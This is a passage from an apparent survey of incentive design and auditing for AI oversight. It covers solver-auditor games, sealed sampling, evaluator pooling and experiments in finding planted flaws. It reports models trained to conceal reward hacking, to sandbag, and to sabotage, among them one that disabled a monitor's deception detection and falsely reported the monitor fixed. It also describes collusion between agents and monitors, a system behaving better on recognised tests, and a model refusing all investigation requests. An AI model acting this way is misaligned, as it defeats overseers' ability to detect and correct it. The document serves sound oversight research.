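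If the agent controls the capital, it also learns privately how efficient the capital is. It expects to profit from this knowledge later, so even an inefficient agent has a reason to stay. The principal, which now knows less, is also more likely to cut later orders, so an efficient agent gains less by hiding its efficiency. Delegation is best when the operation's future efficiency is very uncertain. In an audit, the principal could delegate by letting a testing firm choose and run its own AI tools instead of supplying the tools itself.

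### The objection that the gaps are arbitrary

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that unforeseen events do not by themselves make contracts incomplete. A board and a developer may be unable to describe a future flaw but still foresee that it could cost the public 1,000 and cost the developer 100 to repair. They can write a contract in terms of these costs and add the description when the flaw appears, using a procedure that rewards both sides for describing it truthfully. On this view, the results of incomplete-contract models come from restrictions that economists impose without explaining them.

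Hart and John Moore replied in the same year that such procedures rely on threats that both sides would want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out. If the parties can't rule out renegotiation and the situation is complex enough, a detailed contract may achieve little more than no contract. In 2012, Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues added that the procedures can fail if the parties have even slight doubts about what the other knows. Maskin and Tirole's argument also requires the parties to foresee the costs of a flaw and how likely they are, which is hard to do for an AI system unlike any before it.

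The objection applies to the severity example too, since a principal that can promise to respect a cap could perhaps also promise to respond to reports in a fixed way. The best defence is that outsiders can check the first promise more easily. If a company's deployment system requires an evaluator's digital signature, anyone with access to the records can see whether the company released a model without it. Outsiders would find it much harder to see whether a board responded to a confidential report as it had promised.

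Even a visible grant of authority may not last if the two sides can reopen the decision. In Arve and Honryo's model, the evaluator can prove what it has found and negotiate a joint decision with the principal. Suppose the evaluator has a bias of 0.3, a cap of 0.7 and 90 per cent of the bargaining power. For a flaw of 0.8, it wants a restriction of 1.1 and would get 1.07 by negotiating, so it does not settle for 0.7. Where the cap leaves the evaluator free to choose, the principal prefers to negotiate, because that reduces the overshoot from 0.3 to 0.27. The principal therefore keeps lowering the cap until they negotiate every case. It loses 0.073 on average, but would have lost only 0.054 if both sides had kept to the original cap. If the evaluator had less than about 77 per cent of the bargaining power, the principal would do better to negotiate from the start.

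## Models of AI auditors and the training experiments built on them

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by four researchers at Princeton, introduces a game in which a heavier penalty on an AI solver leads its AI auditor to check less often. The researchers also trained a pair of language models to see whether changing the rewards over time could prevent this.

### The solver and the auditor

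The game has a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides which answers to challenge. A challenged answer goes to a slower and more reliable procedure, such as a human judge, which rules on whether the answer was aligned with what the principal wanted. Training that favours persuasive answers can favour a confident wrong answer over an admission of ignorance, so the game gives the solver a bonus for every misaligned answer, called the *temptation*. The theory applies even if neither model thinks about rewards, because an incentive in this paper is only a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely.

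If the auditor challenges a misaligned answer, the solver loses the *penalty gap*, *G*, which is the difference between its reward for a good verdict and its reward for a bad one. The auditor earns *C* for a catch, loses *F* for a false alarm and pays *A* for every audit. Let *p* be the share of answers that are aligned, *q* the share that the auditor challenges, and *T* the temptation. An aligned answer then earns the solver more than a misaligned one by

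*qG* − *T*,

and each audit earns the auditor, on average,

(1 − *p*)*C* − *pF* − *A*.

The paper calls these the deterrence margin and the audit margin. When the first is positive, training makes the solver more aligned, and when the second is positive, it makes the auditor check more often. Both are zero when

*p* = (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *F*) and *q* = *T*/*G*.

The solver's behaviour therefore depends only on the auditor's rewards, and vice versa. If the auditor has a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2 and a false-alarm cost of 0.5, the solver is aligned 53 per cent of the time. If the solver has a temptation of 0.3 and a penalty gap of 1.5, the auditor challenges 20 per cent of its answers.

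| Rewards | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and not audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 20% | 37% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 3 | 53% | 10% | 42% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 72% | 20% | 22% |

Doubling the penalty leaves the principal with more undetected misbehaviour, and the only gain is fewer audits. To get better answers, the principal has to reward the auditor more for catches or make audits cheaper. People may be easier to deter than the formula implies. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

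Training may never settle at these figures. The auditor has less reason to check when the solver behaves well, and the solver has less reason to behave well when the auditor stops checking, so their behavior can cycle. The principal would most like aligned answers without auditing, but no fixed set of rewards can sustain this while the solver has any incentive to misbehave. The paper therefore proposes that the principal keep changing the rewards to hold the solver and auditor near that outcome.

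The game can also reach an equilibrium in which the auditor challenges every answer. If the judge rules against 10 per cent of answers even when the solver behaves well, an auditor that earns more than 6.5 for each verdict against the solver always gains by auditing. With a large enough penalty gap, the solver then always behaves well, but the principal has to pay for a judge on every answer.

This arrangement is partly central, because a controller sets the rewards, and partly delegated, because the auditor decides which answers to examine more closely. The model assumes that the solver and auditor don't collude. If the solver could share its gains with the auditor, the reward for a catch would also have to match the largest bribe the solver could offer.

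### Training the pair to write and check code

In the experiment, the solver either writes a Python program for a problem or declines. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that a buggy program should fail or declines to challenge it. Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The principal's score is 1 for a correct program that the auditor does not challenge, 0.5 for a wrong program that it catches, 0.1 when the solver declines, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that goes undetected.

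Training took 80 rounds on a pool of 3,609 problems. In each round, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver and then the auditor under it, and measured the principal's average score on separate problems. It favoured sets that had recently scored well but kept trying the others. The researchers compared this method with two solver-auditor pairs trained under fixed rewards and with a solver trained alone. They counted it as a hallucination when the solver submitted a wrong program instead of declining.

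| Training method | Hallucinations on 200 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, using one of the controller's eight sets | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate under changing rewards was 52 per cent below the best of the others. On 400 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, it was 56.8 per cent, 32 per cent below the 84.0 per cent for the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1.

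The solver achieved much of this by declining more often. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the pair trained on rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse than the untrained model on the principal's own scale. But the problems it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer everything in the held-out set, it was wrong on 86 per cent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent of all problems.

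Rewarding a solver for declining can easily make it decline too often. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5 per cent of the held-out problems and every problem on LiveCodeBench. The solver trained alone without this reward did not fall into declining nearly everything, but its hallucination rate did not improve.

One of the pairs with fixed rewards seemed to show the problem that the theory predicts. Just over halfway through training, its auditor was declining to challenge 99.7 per cent of the time. The paper's explanation is that the solver had improved, so checking was no longer worthwhile. That explanation is probably incomplete, because the solver still got about 60 per cent of the held-out problems wrong. The auditor also lost 2 points for an invalid test but nothing for explicitly declining to challenge a wrong program,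 which would discourage a weak auditor from trying.

Most of the improvement under changing rewards came from the solver. The final solver scored 0.18 on the principal's scale when paired with an untrained auditor, compared with 0.21 with its own auditor. The final auditor scored only 0.09 when paired with an untrained solver. The auditor may still have helped the solver improve during training, but the experiment is weaker evidence that training produces a good auditor.

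It is also unclear how much changing the rewards contributed. Two of the controller's eight reward sets paid the solver more for declining than any of the fixed sets did, and the researchers did not train a pair under either set alone. They also trained each main method only once. In another run, the pair did better when the controller changed the rewards half as often, with longer training between changes. A principal that revises its rules before evaluators have adapted to them may learn little about which rules work.

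The controller could tell which rewards worked because it had tests that showed whether each program was correct, but a board that audits a frontier model for deception has no equivalent tests to check against.

### Keeping the auditor alert

For cases without an answer key, the paper proposes hidden spot checks. A judge rules on every answer the auditor flags and on a random share of the rest, and neither model knows in advance which answers the judge will see. When a spot check exposes an error the auditor missed, both models can lose reward. The auditor therefore can't hide every error by flagging nothing.

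Spot checks may still be too weak to deter the solver. With a penalty gap of 1.5 and a reliable judge, checking one unflagged answer in ten reduces a misaligned solver's expected payoff by 0.15, which is half the temptation of 0.3. To deter the solver when the auditor flags nothing, the principal has to check more than 20 per cent of answers, or keep checking 10 per cent and raise the penalty gap above 3. The experiment did not include these checks.

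The paper also sketches a version with several auditors, in which the judge receives an answer once enough of them flag it. More auditors could catch more errors, but each may leave the work to the others or copy their false alarms. The principal should therefore reward flags that contribute to a correct verdict, though the paper leaves open how to measure that contribution.

Doubling the catch reward works in the solver-auditor game partly because the solver can't tell which answers the auditor will challenge. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) instead models AI companies that can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave. The government can't tell thorough auditors from careless ones. A careless auditor never catches an unsafe company. Being thorough lowers an auditor's payoff by 1 and, in the main example, raises its chance of catching an unsafe company to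 60 per cent.

Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. Companies learn to behave safely when their auditor is thorough, so a thorough auditor finds nothing to report and loses the 1 it invested, while a careless auditor loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because thorough auditors still have nobody to catch.

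Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives*, in which the government pays every auditor 1.2 but takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. A thorough auditor whose companies behave safely keeps the payment and earns 0.2 after costs, while a careless auditor loses it and earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

In simulations with 50 auditors and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers, many auditors became thorough where companies would otherwise have taken too much risk, but some stayed careless. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, a thorough auditor keeps the payment only when it catches both companies competing in its market. The chance of that is 36 per cent, so the auditor loses 0.57 on average. A payment above 2.8 would make thoroughness worthwhile even then, but it would also encourage strict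 auditing of low-risk systems.

Bova and colleagues also find that when a government is unsure how large the risks are, private auditors balance safety against excessive regulation better than the government does by regulating companies directly. But a government that uses vigilant incentives still has to find out which unsafe companies its auditors missed. If the harm takes years to appear, the auditor may have spent the money or closed by then.

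Bounties could work better if companies couldn't see how thorough their auditor was. With the same costs and detection rate, a bounty of 10 would then make thorough auditing worthwhile whenever more than one company in six was unsafe.

### Dividing up the audit

A principal can also hide from the AI system which of its tasks will be audited. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that an auditor pick a random sample of the system's real tasks in advance and publish a cryptographic record of the choice, which nobody can read or alter. The auditor opens the record only after the system has done the work, so the system can't behave better on just the audited tasks.

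In deVadoss's simulations, the regulator wants a failure rate below 5 per cent and certifies any system that fails at most 11 of 400 tests. A system that normally fails 6 per cent of tasks, but recognises every test and cuts its failures on tests by 60 per cent, passes an ordinary audit 74 per cent of the time and a sealed audit 0.2 per cent of the time.

The principal can also use the sealed sample to score the evaluator. The evaluator states a failure rate, and its penalty is the average squared difference between that rate and each outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Reporting the true rate minimizes the expected penalty. However, if the true rate is 8 per cent and the evaluator reports 3 per cent, the expected penalty rises by only 0.05² = 0.0025. The principal would have to multiply the penalty many times to outweigh a bribe.

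The proposal gives each party a different job:

- The developer declares what people will use the system for, and pays for extra tests on small groups of users.
- An independent party draws the sealed sample and rules on the results.
- The regulator limits the risk of false certificates for each company, and the company decides how to divide that allowance among its products.
- App stores, cloud providers and similar platforms compare the declared uses with the real ones.

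A developer has a reason to declare mostly easy uses, so the regulator charges a penalty that grows with the difference between declared and actual use. Without the penalty, developers misstated the uses of 98 per cent of 500 simulated products, and products that should have failed passed 46 per cent of the time. A strong penalty reduced that pass rate to 0.2 per cent, although developers still misstated the uses of 12 per cent of products.

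An overall audit can miss harm to a small group. A system that fails on 15 per cent of one group's tasks and 2 per cent of all others passes the 400-test audit 85 per cent of the time if that group accounts for 1 per cent of tasks. A reliable audit of the group needs 312 tests on its tasks, or about 31,200 tests if the auditor samples from all tasks at random. This favours a specialist evaluator who can test the group directly.

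All of this evidence comes from simulated data. Whoever rules on the sealed results can still corrupt the whole scheme, and deVadoss leaves open who should oversee the platforms.

### Paying for a second opinion

A principal may not be able to afford to check every result thoroughly. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study contracts in which the principal first sees a cheap signal and can then pay for a better one.

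In the simplest example, an AI provider secretly chooses between a poor model that costs nothing to run and a good one that costs 1. The good model's output is worth 2 to the client, and the poor model's is worth nothing. The cheap signal is useless, but an inspection costs 1 and reveals which model the provider ran. To get the good model, the client has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, so it gains nothing. If the client could trust the provider, the two could share a gain of 1.

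In theory, random inspection could solve this. The client could promise to inspect one job in 1,000 and pay 1,000 if it finds the good model. The provider would still earn 1 on average, inspections would cost only 0.001 per job, and the client would gain 0.999. Inspecting one job in a million for a proportionally larger prize would be better still, and so on, so there is no best contract. Real providers are unlikely to accept this gamble, and few clients could afford the prize.

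Garbuz and her co-authors therefore consider a rule that forbids the client from paying more after an inspection than without one. In this example the rule removes the whole gain. A client that inspects half the jobs has to pay 2 for every job that isn't faulty, plus an average of 0.5 for inspections, and the output is worth only 2. In other cases random inspection still saves money under this rule.

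Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, apply the idea to benchmark data. A provider chooses among three OpenAI models to answer questions. The client can see the length of an answer for free and can pay a human judge to compare it with a reference answer. The best contract pays 3 cents for any answer longer than 250 characters without checking it. It sends shorter answers to the judge and pays 47 cents for each one the judge prefers to the reference. The client gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14 per cent more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to answer length. This assumes a good answer is worth $2, and no real provider worked under the contract.

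When the task is fixing software bugs, the client's best use of extra tests depends on their price. If they are cheap, the client should run them on work that passed the first tests. If they cost more, it should run them only on work that failed, and if they are very expensive, it should not run them at all. By analogy, a board could put every model through automated tests and call in a human team only after certain results.

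When the provider has many models to choose from and the two evaluations are related, even a near-optimal contract is NP-hard to find, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. These contracts also treat the second opinion as truthful, so if an evaluator provides it, the principal has to consider that evaluator's incentives too.

### Warnings that the principal ignores

Even an honest evaluator helps only if the principal acts on its warnings. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a warning can fail when the AI and the human want the same thing but each knows something the other doesn't.

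A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator can't see. The operator knows how much she cares about speed and safety, which the robot doesn't know. To her, the retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is broken, so her expected value is

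0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

and she would let the robot go ahead. The robot can act without asking, in which case she can't stop it, or it can ask first at a cost of 100.

If the operator treats requests as routine, she learns nothing from them and approves them. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead even when it knows the bracket is broken. Under the best joint plan, the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. The operator then learns of the danger from the request and stops the retrieval. The robot thinks there is an even chance that she is a different kind of operator, who would want the retrieval anyway. Even so, the plan gains the team 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average.

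The robot has no bias, unlike the evaluator in the severity example, so the loss comes entirely from how the operator interprets its request. If only one bracket in 20 were broken, the operator would have reason to stop the robot only if the robot asked in fewer than about 10 per cent of the safe cases. A safety team that attaches a warning to every report could have the same problem with its board.

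Repetition can fix the problem, though sometimes only after an accident. With a broken bracket, 90 per cent of retrievals end in a dropped item or a toppled stack. This never happens with a sound bracket, so the operator learns from the first accident that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also keep asking while she ignores it, if its requests change what she believes in the next round. Neither remedy helps much if the first accident is a catastrophe. Tong's model also leaves out lasting physical damage, because each round starts afresh.

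### How many evaluators can stop a harm

An evaluator with the authority to act doesn't have to persuade anyone. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask how to divide such authority among several agents. They call an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point before it happened, the agent could have prevented it whatever the others did. A decision process has *peer k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome.

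Their first example has three factories and three lakes, A, B and C. The first factory can dump its waste in A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in C or A. Fish die if two factories use the same lake. If the first factory chooses A and the second chooses C, the third kills fish whichever lake it uses. No single factory could have guaranteed the fish's safety at any point, so nobody is responsible. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always keep the fish alive, and the process has one-oversight.

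In a larger example, one AI agent controls the first three of six factories and another controls the last three. Four factories can reach each lake, and fish die only if all four dump there. Either agent can put one load in each lake. The other can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake gets four. Each agent can therefore prevent the harm alone, which gives two-oversight.

Two-oversight protects against one faulty or rogue agent, and (*k* + 1)-oversight protects against *k* colluding agents. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among only *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding it. Two-oversight therefore needs two agents but never more. Dividing control among too many agents can leave nobody able to prevent a harm.

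A security firm might have the power to withhold a model's internet access, while a biology laboratory can withhold the model's answers about pathogens. Only the firm can then prevent an online attack, so the attack can happen if the firm fails. If each can block the whole release, either can prevent the attack. But giving more evaluators a veto also means that more safe releases are blocked. If five evaluators each wrongly block 5 per cent of safe releases, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 23 per cent.

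The definition doesn't account for the downsides of unnecessary vetoes. It also treats an evaluator with the power to stop a release as responsible, even if the evaluator had no way of knowing about the flaw. Two copies of the same model count as two agents, although the same input might fool both.

### Open problems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this last problem in its research agenda on economic theory. Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on independent models that check one another, and AISI asks what precise definition of independence these proposals need. Evaluators from different companies could still share training data, for example.

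The agenda's open question about actions a contract can't cover also applies to AI agents that may be misaligned. For example, a log makes it easy to check whether an agent followed a rule against contacting an outside server, but not whether it followed a rule against searching half-heartedly for flaws.

Preventing AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them is another open problem, and AI agents may be able to collude in ways that people can't. If two agents can inspect each other's code, each may be able to verify that the other will keep a promise. Economists often assume that people carry out a threat or a promise only if it is still in their interest when the time comes, but AISI suggests that this assumption may be too narrow for such agents. An AI developer's agent and an AI evaluator might then keep a side deal that people would break because no court would enforce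 it.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, whose theory treats training rewards and permissions as tools for controlling AI. The grant is part of a £27 million programme. One part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. The other studies *memory design*, the choice of what an AI system remembers and forgets.

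Kofman and Lawarree's scheme for occasional follow-up audits depends on some evaluators not knowing whether a colleague has already examined the system. A human evaluator may hear about the earlier audit from a colleague or from the developer. A principal could keep an AI evaluator from finding out by controlling what it remembers and whom it can contact.

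## Experiments in which people and AI agents audit models

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the auditors, which nobody can do in a real audit. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer too. If the principal controls what an AI agent remembers, the agent can play the same game repeatedly from the start, and researchers use these repeated runs to measure how good it is as an evaluator.

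### Looking for a planted flaw

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a game of this kind for human teams. They trained a language model to engage in reward hacking, which means doing whatever scores well in training even if the developer didn't want it, and to conceal that this was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. A board that hired one of the teams at random would have had a one-in-four chance of not learning about the objective, while any two teams would have included at least one that found it. With only four teams and one model, though, the proportions could easily have been different.

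Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator agent that later played the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. Under realistic conditions it found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, and the training-data search and interpretability tools were key to its successes. A developer could therefore make an audit fail without bribing anyone, by refusing auditors this access.

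Access to a model's internals doesn't always help as much. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. With chat alone, their investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Interpretability tools helped it with some models and hindered it with others. The best tool, which needed no access to the internals, used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

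The scoring behind these rates was lenient. The agent could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right, whereas a real principal would still have to work out which one. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a frontier model whose flaws arose by accident.

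In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team could not reliably distinguish benign models from models that sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose. This was partly because the researchers had given the benign models odd habits that looked suspicious. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out its hidden ability, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a principal choosing a restriction, who needs to know what the model can do but not whether it was hiding that ability.

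AI assistance makes human auditors more productive, but many don't benefit. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make a generative AI system fail in particular ways. On average, 4.0 per cent of their attempts succeeded without AI assistance and 14.2 per cent with it. But 35 of the 71 never succeeded, with or without assistance, so the other 36 averaged about 8 per cent alone and 28 per cent with help. A principal that counts its evaluators but doesn't test them could be paying many who find nothing.

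In all these studies, the researchers chose the flaw or the kind of failure. *How good are slop vestigators* instead uses a real incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human investigators published the logs and a report. The benchmark has an AI agent write its own report from the logs, and scores it mostly on how many of 38 findings from the human report it recovers. Claude Opus 5 did best of twelve models, with an average score of 51.5 per cent. More time usually helped. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 29 per cent with ten minutes to 48.6 per cent with two hours.

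GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4 per cent, partly because it was poor at choosing what to include in a report of at most 3,000 words. When the researchers asked for 5,000 words, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 percentage points, more than any other model's. An evaluator can thus leave out findings it has no reason to hide, and a board can recover some of them by asking for a longer report. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, refused every request to investigate. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of logs, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice missing ones.

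### Pooling the findings of many evaluators

Anthropic noticed that its investigator agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. To counter this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had an AI agent combine their findings in an outer loop. The success rate rose from 13 to 42 per cent without any improvement to the individual evaluators. This setup matches a centre with many advisers, with an AI model acting as the centre.

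Pooling could in principle do more. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success and the runs fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ,

which is 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. The pooled system therefore did about as well as four independent runs would have done with a centre that always recognised the right answer. Perhaps many of the runs fixated on the same wrong idea, in which case the principal needs more varied evaluators. Or perhaps some runs found the objective and the outer loop failed to pick it out, in which case the principal needs a better centre. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these. Anthropic also cautions that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so both figures may be too high.

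In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded each evaluator's findings before pooling them. Five AI models audited a test for AI agents with 50 bioinformatics tasks. Human experts had separately revised 17 of the tasks, and the researchers broke those revisions down into 24 errors. A model got credit only if it identified the same underlying cause as the experts.

| Evaluator | Known errors found, of 24 | All findings reported |
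|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 |

Together, the five models found 83 per cent of the errors, compared with 54 per cent for the best single model, and the audit cost less than $15. If the models' misses had been unrelated, the five together would have missed only about one error, but they missed four. They found as many errors as about three independent evaluators of average ability would have found.

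The pool also gave the centre 383 findings to sort through, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to go through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions. Most were warnings or minor clarifications, but 24 pointed to five further possible errors. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models caught this, though the experts had not flagged it. Sorting was quick because these findings are hard information, and soft information would take much longer to sort.

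An AI model that sorts evaluators' findings can lose what they found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's detection of deception and self-preservation and reported that the service was fixed. An auditing agent put the models through roughly 700 kinds of scenario, scored each transcript and wrote a summary of each model.

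The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three models that sabotaged. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them, because all five models also misbehaved in more diffuse ways. If 10 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04, which is close to a harmless model's score.

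Treutlein and colleagues add that the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves less. The human auditor was also one of the researchers and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced auditor might have done worse. Still, a board can take the simple precaution of asking for the most alarming transcripts as well as the average.

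Delegation is another way to keep findings from getting lost. If each evaluator can block a release by itself, its findings can affect the decision without first passing through a summary. But the evaluators that together found 20 of the 24 errors also produced hundreds of other findings, and under this rule a minor clarification could hold up a release. As a compromise, any evaluator could send a finding directly to the board, which would still make the decision.

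### Evaluators who miss the same things

Shared blind spots matter more with five evaluators than with two. If each misses a flaw 30 per cent of the time, all five miss it 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵) when their errors are independent, but 30 per cent when their errors are identical. Most real groups are somewhere in between. For example, suppose a fifth of all flaws are invisible to every current method, and each evaluator independently misses 12.5 per cent of the remaining flaws. Each evaluator still misses 30 per cent overall.

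| Number of evaluators | Independent errors | A fifth of flaws invisible to all | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20% | 30% |

In the middle column, the second evaluator is well worth having, but the next three add almost nothing. The principal would do better to spend the money for those three on one evaluator with a new method that reveals some of the invisible flaws.

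To find out where real models fall in this range, researchers have to separate shared errors from agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both be wrong on 1 per cent, even if their errors are unrelated. They therefore match on 82 per cent of questions by luck. A measure called *error consistency* asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models fill:

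*k* = (observed match − chance match)/(1 − chance match).

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, *k* = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If two evaluators each miss 30 per cent of flaws and *k* = 0.5, both miss 19.5 per cent, halfway between 9 per cent for independent errors and 30 per cent for identical ones.

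*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure so that two models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. The refined measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, not only its first choice. By this measure, the more capable models in the study made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a principal that replaces all its AI evaluators with the strongest available ones will get better evaluators whose mistakes are more alike. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but all five newer models in the bioinformatics test missed some of the same errors, which suggests that the problem persists. However, some of the experts' errors may simply have been harder to find than others.

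Models also judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model as right 67 per cent of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy.

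This undermines the common precaution of barring a model from judging its own output, since another model may share its blind spots. An AI model acting as a central aggregator of several evaluators' reports might also be more convinced by reports from models similar to itself, although Goel and colleagues did not test this.

An auditor from an independent organisation can still miss many failures if it uses the same model as the organisation it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* presents a numerical model of four kinds of failure, in which an outside firm using an AI auditor from the same family as the audited system catches 90 per cent of one kind but only 8.9 per cent of each of the others. The parameters are illustrative, not measured, so the figures show only how much could depend on the choice of auditing model. In practice, a different organisation may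 also bring different tests. When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

Evaluators can also become more alike by reading each other's work. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations that another auditing agent, Petri, had held with the target. The investigator scored 30.9 per cent overall with the summaries, slightly worse than without them. It detected the target's tendency to give in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries, but detected its strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. With the summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it devoted its questions to Petri's hypotheses.

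A principal could have some evaluators work alone and give Petri's findings to others, to get the benefits of both approaches. It could also let evaluators see each other's findings only after they have filed a first report. Keeping first reports independent is a reason to delay contact between evaluators, as is the risk of side deals, though delay reduces the benefit of sharing what they know.

### Reports that nobody can check

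In an auditing game with a planted flaw, the researchers know the right answer and can pay or score evaluators for giving it. A principal who doesn't know the answer can compare evaluators with each other, but paying them to agree would be a mistake. If one system in ten is flawed, an evaluator who calls every system clean without checking any of them will agree 90 per cent of the time with an evaluator who is always right.

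*Peer prediction* is a family of scoring rules designed for this problem. In one version, two evaluators judge many systems, and each evaluator's score is the rate at which they agree about the same system minus the rate at which one's verdict on one system matches the other's verdict on a different system. The evaluator who calls everything clean matches its perfect colleague 90 per cent of the time in both comparisons, so it scores 0. Two perfect evaluators always agree about the same system and match on different systems 82 per cent of the time, so each scores 0.18. As in the measure of shared errors, only agreement beyond chance counts.

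The rule fails if the evaluators can agree on something that is easier to see than the flaw. Suppose half of all developers write untidy documentation, and both evaluators flag exactly those systems. Their verdicts always match on the same system and match half the time on different systems, so each evaluator scores 0.5, nearly three times what it would score for reporting the truth. Two copies of one model could settle on such an irrelevant cue in training without conspiring, since doing so would raise their scores. A principal could check a few systems thoroughly to test the agreed verdicts, but it would again be relying partly on an answer key.

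Human specialists can help check an AI evaluator even when none of them could judge its whole answer. Suppose an AI evaluator attributes each incident to one of four causes, each in a different specialist's field. For each incident, the principal picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the cause lies in that specialist's field. Suppose the AI blamed that field in 10 per cent of the incidents where the specialist says no. In those incidents, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of naming the chosen specialist's field, so the AI must be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

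This estimates how often the AI is wrong, but it doesn't correct most of the individual mistakes. It also assumes that every incident has exactly one cause and that the specialists know their own fields. Specialists working separately could all miss a flaw that arises only from a combination, such as internet access and knowledge of pathogens.

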